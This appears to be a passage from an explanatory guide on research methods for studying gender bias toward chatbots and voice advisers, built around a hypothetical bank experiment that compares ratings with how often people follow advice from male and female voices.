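In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) analysed conversation logs from nine chatbots. Six had human bodies (three male and three female), two had no body, and one looked like a robot. They compiled a dictionary of sexual slang and insults and searched the logs for these words. Users directed more swearing and sexual attention at the female chatbots and attributed negative stereotypes to them more often. Gender affected the style of the conversations more than their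 topics. With so few chatbots, one character that invited flirting could have considerably changed the comparison between male and female chatbots.

*The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (Silvervarg, Raukola and colleagues, 2012) reports that an androgynous-looking teachable agent received less abuse than a female-looking one. A teachable agent is a character in educational software that students instruct, and an ECA is an embodied conversational agent, one with a visible face or body. Because the study varied the appearance of one kind of agent, it is better evidence about the effect of gender than a comparison of separate chatbots.

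Verena Rieser's research team built a chatbot with a female persona for Amazon's Alexa competition. According to the New Statesman (2021), they found that some abuse came from frustration when the system worked badly, but some users began with severe gender-based abuse or switched to it suddenly during a normal conversation. The wording of the gender-based abuse shows that users were responding to a female persona, but measuring how much abuse the persona added would require a male version of the same chatbot for comparison.

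### How common abuse is

InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* repeats a claim that "up to 50%" of exchanges between people and machines are verbally abusive. Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 English conversations that people had with 25 language models on a public testing site in 2023. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that users mistreated the model in only 0.90% of their messages. The two figures may count different things, and people on a testing site may behave differently from ordinary users, but half of all exchanges is not a believable average for language models.

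The uncorrected results depend heavily on the detector. Zeng and colleagues used a list of phrases, such as insults and threats, and an automatic content filter, which agreed very little (kappa = 0.12). The filter mostly caught requests for offensive material, and only 8% of the messages that it alone flagged as harassment were aimed at the model. The list's profanity patterns were right about 12% of the time. An unchecked word search could therefore make a female chatbot seem to attract more abuse if its users asked it for more sexual stories.

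### Users who choose their agents

Logs record what people do when no experimenter is watching, but their users have usually chosen which agent to talk to. In an invented example, an app offers a male and a female persona, and each has 10,000 conversations. Some users are only there to see what they can make the chatbot say. They are abusive in 20% of their conversations, whichever persona they use, and everyone else is abusive in 1%. More of the first group pick the female persona:

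| | Female persona | Male persona |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with users testing its limits | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Abusive conversations | 670 | 290 |
| Share that are abusive | 6.7% | 2.9% |

The female persona receives more than twice as much abuse as the male one, although nobody treats it worse than they would have treated the male persona. The difference in who chooses each persona may reflect gender stereotypes, but that is a separate question from whether a given person would treat the two personas differently.

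Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real logs. The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Some models therefore attracted more hostile users, or hostile users deliberately chose them.

The first message to a gendered agent is harder to interpret because users have already seen a name or a face. A difference between agents could come from bias or from which users chose each agent. Later messages also depend on the agent's replies. In the same logs, the list of phrases flagged 3.16% of users' messages after an apology and 1.66% after other replies. A female persona that apologised more often might receive more abuse because of the apologies, although difficult conversations could equally produce both the apologies and the hostility.

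Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, ranging from affectionate to abusive. The conversations came from screenshots on Reddit, so users had chosen both the chatbot and the part to post, and people may post shocking exchanges for entertainment. On Character.AI, a site where users create chatbots for one another, a chatbot's gender is also tied to the role it plays. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that the chatbots' opening messages tended to portray the user as more feminine and less powerful than the other characters, who were often male and included bullies. A user who insults a male bully may be playing along with the story.

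The most direct solution is to assign the agent's gender at random. The invented bank could give each new customer a male- or female-sounding assistant and compare the first messages they send, which the assistant's replies can't have influenced. If customers can change the voice, the bank should still group them by the voice they were originally given, since those who switch may differ from those who don't. In 2021 Apple announced that people setting up Siri would choose its voice. This removed a default that many thought reinforced stereotypes, but it makes later differences between users of each voice harder to attribute to the voice's gender.

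## Combining questionnaires and behaviour in one study

Researchers who assign an agent's gender at random can record how people treat the agent and then ask the same people what they think of it. This lets them test whether gender affects judgements and actions differently. But each measure can influence the other, and one may be much more precise.

### A savings adviser with 24 voices

The bank recruits 600 women and 600 men to test a voice adviser for savers. Each person answers 20 multiple-choice questions online, such as which of three accounts would leave a customer with the most money after five years. For each question, they choose an answer, hear the adviser recommend one and choose again, earning 20p if their final answer is correct. Afterwards they rate the adviser, guess what the study was about and, finally, say what gender they thought the adviser was.

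Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence to study an AI symptom checker in *What's the Difference?*. Their 81 participants chose one of three diagnoses for a described patient, heard a scripted recommendation in a human-like or machine-like voice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the adviser disagreed with them and 1.2% when it agreed. Because disagreements provide nearly all the information about reliance, the bank's behavioural score is the share of disagreements in which a participant switches to the adviser's answer.

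The adviser is right on 12 questions and wrong on 8, and every voice gives the same advice on the same question. If people get half the questions right on their own, they will disagree with about 6 of the 12 correct recommendations and about 6 of the 8 incorrect ones, since they will sometimes have chosen the same wrong answer as the adviser. The bank can then score switches to correct and incorrect advice separately, with roughly equal numbers of disagreements for each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, also separated the two. Its participants rated how much the AI had influenced their decisions as well. The bank should copy that question, because people would then be reporting on the same thing that the switching score measures.

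Ratings and behaviour are hard to compare when they concern different things. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants said whether they trusted an AI system to give correct information. They also played an investment game with the AI, which the researchers described as motivated to maximise its own points. Someone could sensibly believe its information and still send it nothing. The bank should therefore ask how good the savings advice was and how many of the 20 recommendations were correct. Asking for a number also reduces the problem of shifting standards.

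The study measures behaviour before ratings because people who have just called an adviser competent may follow its advice to be consistent. But someone who has followed the advice ten times may also rate the adviser highly to justify having done so. To measure this effect, the bank could have another 300 people listen to the advice and rate the adviser without answering any questions.

Each participant hears only one voice, so the comparison is between subjects. In a within-subjects comparison, each would hear a male voice for half the questions and a female voice for the rest. The bank could then need as few as a quarter of the participants if people's scores with the two voices had a correlation of 0.5. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues could reasonably let everyone hear both of their voices, because few people worry about seeming prejudiced against a machine-like voice. But hearing a male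 and a female voice would make the purpose of the bank's study easy to guess. People may also trust the second voice less because the first gave them bad advice. Every participant gets both correct and incorrect advice, because mixing them doesn't reveal that the study is about gender.

The bank uses 12 male and 12 female voices, and 50 people hear each one. With a single pair, any other difference between the voices could look like an effect of gender. Mahmood and Huang's feminine voice, for example, sounded more human than their masculine one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' human-like voice also sounded more clearly female, so if it had changed people's decisions, the researchers could not have told whether human-likeness or gender was responsible.

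Creating male and female voices in the same way doesn't guarantee that they match. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) used one procedure to make introverted and extroverted versions of a female and a male agent's voice. Listeners perceived a difference in extroversion between the female versions but not reliably between the male ones.

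The bank should therefore test its voices first. It can set them to the same loudness and speed, ask separate listeners to transcribe them and drop any that are hard to understand. It should not match the voices on how warm or competent they sound. A female voice might sound less competent because of a stereotype, and matching on competence would then remove part of the bias the bank wants to measure.

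The advice is a fixed script. A live language model would be more realistic, but its replies would vary with what each person said. The bank could use a live model in a follow-up once it knows how people respond to identical words.

### Checking which gender people perceived

Many researchers never check whether participants perceive an agent's gender as intended. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2014 to 2024. It assessed 191 papers for eligibility and included 51. It excluded 54, or 28% of those assessed, because the researchers had manipulated an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it.

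Even among the 51 included papers, seven had no manipulation check and another seven did not report whether they had one. The most common check was a rating on a scale, such as from feminine to masculine. People might choose the midpoint of that scale whether they hear both masculine and feminine qualities in a voice or neither. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity distinguish these cases. An open question lets people use their own words, but asking whether an agent has a gender suggests that it might. Asking people to name the agent avoids this hint, but researchers must then decide what gender a name like "Sam" implies.

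Seaborn and colleagues recommend that researchers name and define the concept of gender they are using, justify their choice of measures and report how they applied them. The bank could define perceived gender as how masculine and how feminine a listener considers a voice. It would measure this with two seven-point scales and a "no gender" box, and publish the exact wording and the average answers for each voice.

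*A Cracked Mirror* shows why language models need such checks too. In October 2026, 1,060 US adults chatted with its models and rated them on the same 0-to-6 scale that the researchers had used to instruct the models. Participants perceived the most extreme styles as less extreme than instructed. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Since a topic can affect perceived gender, the bank should test its voices with savings advice rather than neutral sentences.

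The question about the adviser's perceived gender comes last because it reveals the study's purpose. By then, a participant's experience with the adviser may have influenced the answer. The bank should therefore also collect gender ratings from the listeners who help to choose the voices, since they do not decide whether to follow the advice.

People who misidentify the voice's gender should stay in the main analysis. If participants who distrust a female adviser are more likely to tick "no gender", removing them would leave mostly people who trusted the female voices and could hide a bias against them. A separate analysis can group people by the gender they perceived, as Han and colleagues did with AI managers.

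### People, voices and sample size

For each disagreement, the bank can model whether the participant switches:

log-odds of switching = baseline + voice gender + advice accuracy + (voice gender × advice accuracy) + person + question + voice

The multiplied term tests whether the gap between male and female voices differs for correct and incorrect advice. The last three terms are random effects. They allow for some people switching more readily, some questions leading to more switching, and some voices being more persuasive for reasons other than gender. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues included random effects for people and medical cases, but they used only one voice of each style, so they could not separate the effect of a style from that of the particular voice.

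The number of voices can matter more than the number of participants. Suppose voices of the same gender typically differ in persuasiveness by 0.1 standard deviations of participants' switching scores. With 12 voices per gender and 1,200 participants, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a gender gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. With one voice per gender, the gap would have to be about 0.43 for the bank to have the same chance. A million participants would lower that only to about 0.40, because adding participants doesn't show whether the two voices are typical of their genders.

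Testing whether men and women respond differently to the voices requires more people because it compares two gaps, each estimated from half the sample. In the bank's study, the men's and women's gaps would have to differ by about 0.32 standard deviations for the study to detect the difference. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gender gap takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall gap itself, and detecting one half that size takes about sixteen times as many.

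These calculations depend on guesses about how much people and voices vary. *A Cracked Mirror* used a pilot study and simulations to choose its sample size. The bank could also simulate thousands of datasets with plausible values and count how often its analysis detects the effect.

### Testing for a dissociation

Suppose the male voices increase switching by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the female ones, and increase ratings by 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.07. The effect on switching is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and the effect on ratings is not (p = 0.15). The bank might conclude that the voice's gender affects people's behaviour but not their ratings.

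To establish such a dissociation, the bank has to test the difference between the two gaps, which is 0.12. If switching scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of that difference is about 0.083, which gives p = 0.15. The bank can run this test by converting both scores to standard deviation units and analysing them in one model, with a term for whether the effect of voice gender depends on the type of measure.

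The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a similar example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the effect of 25 is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

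The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, which found it in about half of those that varied two or more factors together. In the paper's own sample, researchers who compared how the sexes responded to a treatment ran the necessary test only 29% of the time.

In research on unconscious perception, similar reasoning has led to conclusions that the data do not support. Researchers show people an image that is very hard to see. If people can't say what kind of image it was but it still affects their reaction times, the researchers conclude that they processed it unconsciously. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, use the weights of newborn babies to explain the problem. Someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about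 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet the average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys clearly differ. The guesses and the averages contain the same information, but averaging makes it look much stronger.

Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, put both measures on one scale for 80 conditions from 16 brain-imaging studies. Only eight provided evidence of unconscious processing. The bank could make a similar mistake, because its switching score averages about 12 decisions, while a rating may be a single answer.

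### Unreliable measures

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people and not random error. Low reliability makes the correlation between two measures look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation between people's ratings of an adviser and their switching is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.87 (the alpha of Mahmood and Huang's warmth scale), and the switching score has a reliability of 0.40. The bank would observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.87 × 0.40), or about 0.30. It might then conclude that the ratings have little to do with switching, when much of the drop from 0.5 comes from noise in the switching score.

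The bank can estimate the reliability of switching by comparing each person's scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. Doubling the number of disagreements should increase the reliability from 0.40 to about 0.57 and the observed correlation to about 0.35, as long as people don't get bored.

Unreliability also affects the test for a dissociation, because random error increases the standard deviation that the bank divides by. If gender's true effect were 0.25 standard deviations on both ratings and switching, the measured effect, with the same reliabilities, would be 0.23 on ratings and 0.16 on switching. The bank should therefore report the comparison with and without a correction for reliability. The corrected figures are less certain because the bank has to estimate the reliabilities too.

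Ratings and switching dissociate when the adviser's gender affects them differently. A weak correlation between the two measures does not show this. People who rate the adviser highly may be no more likely than others to follow it, even though male voices increase both measures equally.

*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for double dissociations, in which the same change has opposite effects on two measures. In the bank's study, people might rate the female voices higher but switch more often for the male ones. Unreliable scores make effects look smaller but don't reverse them, so interpreting this result would take fewer assumptions than interpreting a large effect on one measure and a small effect on the other. Both effects would still have to be too large to attribute to chance. Even then, the result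 might mean only that people find female voices pleasant and male voices expert.

### Many outcomes and preregistration

A study that combines questionnaires with behaviour measures many outcomes, and some will differ between the voices by chance. Mahmood and Huang's two tables of behavioural results contain 31 tests. If there were no real effects, about 1.6 of those tests would have p-values below 0.05 on average. Six did, and three of those involved the voice's gender.

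Six significant effects are more than chance would usually produce, so some may be real, but the count doesn't show which ones. The tests also use the same 40 people and related behaviours, so false positives can occur in clusters. A Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0016. The smallest p-value was 0.011, so no effect passes. The effects also fail a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%.

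The bank can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance which results matter most. *How to Use and Report on p-values* notes that some leading journals suggest giving a p-value only for the primary outcome. The bank would name two primary outcomes, the overall switching score and the rating of the savings advice, along with the difference between the gender gaps on them. It would report everything else, including any reactions it codes from video, as exploratory.

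Researchers should preregister these choices by filing a dated public plan before they collect data. The plan should also include the statistical model, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Otherwise, researchers who find no gap in overall switching could look at incorrect advice only, then at men only, and present whichever result was significant as the one they had expected. They can still explore the data in these ways if they say so and test any interesting result on new participants.

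### Interpreting the four possible results

The bank's two main measures can produce four combinations of results, and each has several explanations:

| Bias appears in | Possible meaning | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and behaviour | A stereotype affects opinions and decisions | Voices of one gender are clearer; people rate the adviser to justify following it | Use new, equally clear voices; get ratings from people who made no decisions |
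| Ratings only | A stereotype affects opinions but not decisions | The behavioural score is too noisy; the ratings concern a different quality; people say what they think researchers expect | Add more disagreements; ask about the advice itself |
| Behaviour only | People conceal a bias or don't notice it | The ratings are too general or too noisy; voices of one gender are clearer | Compare private and public ratings; ask for numbers; use new voices |
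| Neither | Any bias is too small to matter | The study has too few people or voices; people miss the gender cue; men's and women's biases cancel out | Test for equality; check perceived gender; recruit more people to compare men and women |

Before using the table, the bank has to test for a dissociation by checking whether the two gaps differ significantly from each other. If only one gap is significant but the difference between them isn't, the study hasn't shown which combination is correct. The best next step is to collect more data.

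When both measures favour the male voices, a stereotype is a good explanation, but people might also prefer and follow those voices because they are easier to understand. The bank has 24 voices, so it can check whether the gap remains among voices that listeners transcribed equally well. Agreement between the measures also doesn't show that low opinions of the female adviser caused people to ignore it. To test this, the bank would need to change those opinions, for example by showing some participants the adviser's good record beforehand, and see whether the gap in switching shrinks.

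Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, which varied the style of the voice rather than its gender, found a difference only in ratings. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy than the machine-like one, but the voice had no significant effect on their diagnoses. They rated the two voices as equally competent. Competence may matter more than warmth when people decide whether to accept a diagnosis, so the ratings and the behaviour may conflict less than they seem to. The behavioural result is also imprecise. The odds of changing a diagnosis with the machine-like voice could have been anywhere from half to five times the odds with the human-like voice (95% confidence interval).

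Researchers are most likely to call a gap implicit bias when it appears only in behaviour, as in the bank's original records. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* warns against confusing a measure with the mental process it is supposed to reveal. The switching score alone can't show whether people are unaware of a bias or concealing it. Comparing private with public ratings would test for concealment, and asking for numerical estimates would test for shifting standards.

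*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it. One called it "terrible at math", but one reason for using it was that nobody else was available at two in the morning. Such convenience would increase reliance on male and female advisers alike, so it can't explain a gap between them. But it could hide a gap if people who have no alternative follow the advice whichever voice gives it.

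If neither measure shows a gap, the bank should test for equivalence. With estimated gaps of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.07, it could rule out an average gap of 0.2 standard deviations on either measure. Men and women could still have opposite biases that cancel out, and 1,200 people might not be enough to detect this.

### Consent and debriefing

Telling people in advance that a study is about gender bias would probably change how they behave. But if researchers don't tell them, participants can't fully judge what they are agreeing to. The bank can leave out the purpose without lying. Its consent form can tell participants that they will test a voice adviser, that researchers will record their choices, that some of the advice may be wrong and that they will learn more about the study at the end. The warning about wrong advice may make people rely less on every voice, but it seems worth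 including for the sake of honesty.

Recording people's reactions is more intrusive than recording quiz answers, because people don't usually think of a smile as an answer to a research question and may not be able to control it. Mahmood and Huang, who coded reactions from video, told participants that they were testing a prototype smart speaker, and an ethics board approved the consent form. If the bank films participants, it should at least tell them beforehand and delete the recordings after coding them.

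The debriefing should correct any false beliefs the study created. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues told everyone that they had set up the recommendations in advance and that these were not medical advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that their adviser might have had instructions to mislead them. They also saw the correct answers beside their own answers from before and after talking to it. The bank should do the same, since someone might otherwise choose a real savings account based on its incorrect advice. It could also pay everyone the full bonus for the eight questions on which the adviser was wrong.

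After explaining that the study was about gender, the bank should let people withdraw their data. This could distort the results if those who ignored a female adviser are the most likely to withdraw, so the bank should report how many people withdrew for each voice. It should not tell anyone that they are biased, because each participant heard only one voice and the study can measure only a difference between groups, not an individual's bias.

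Answers about an agent's gender can also be sensitive. Seaborn and colleagues warn that trans and non-binary people may give noticeably different ratings, which someone might use to infer a participant's own gender. The bank should store the answers securely and remove identifying details before sharing the data.

Testing real customers inside the bank's app would be more realistic but would need stricter limits. The bank could assign the voices at random and give everyone the same good advice, but it could not deliberately give customers wrong advice about their own savings. It would have to study reliance on incorrect advice in the quiz, where the most anyone can lose is a small bonus.
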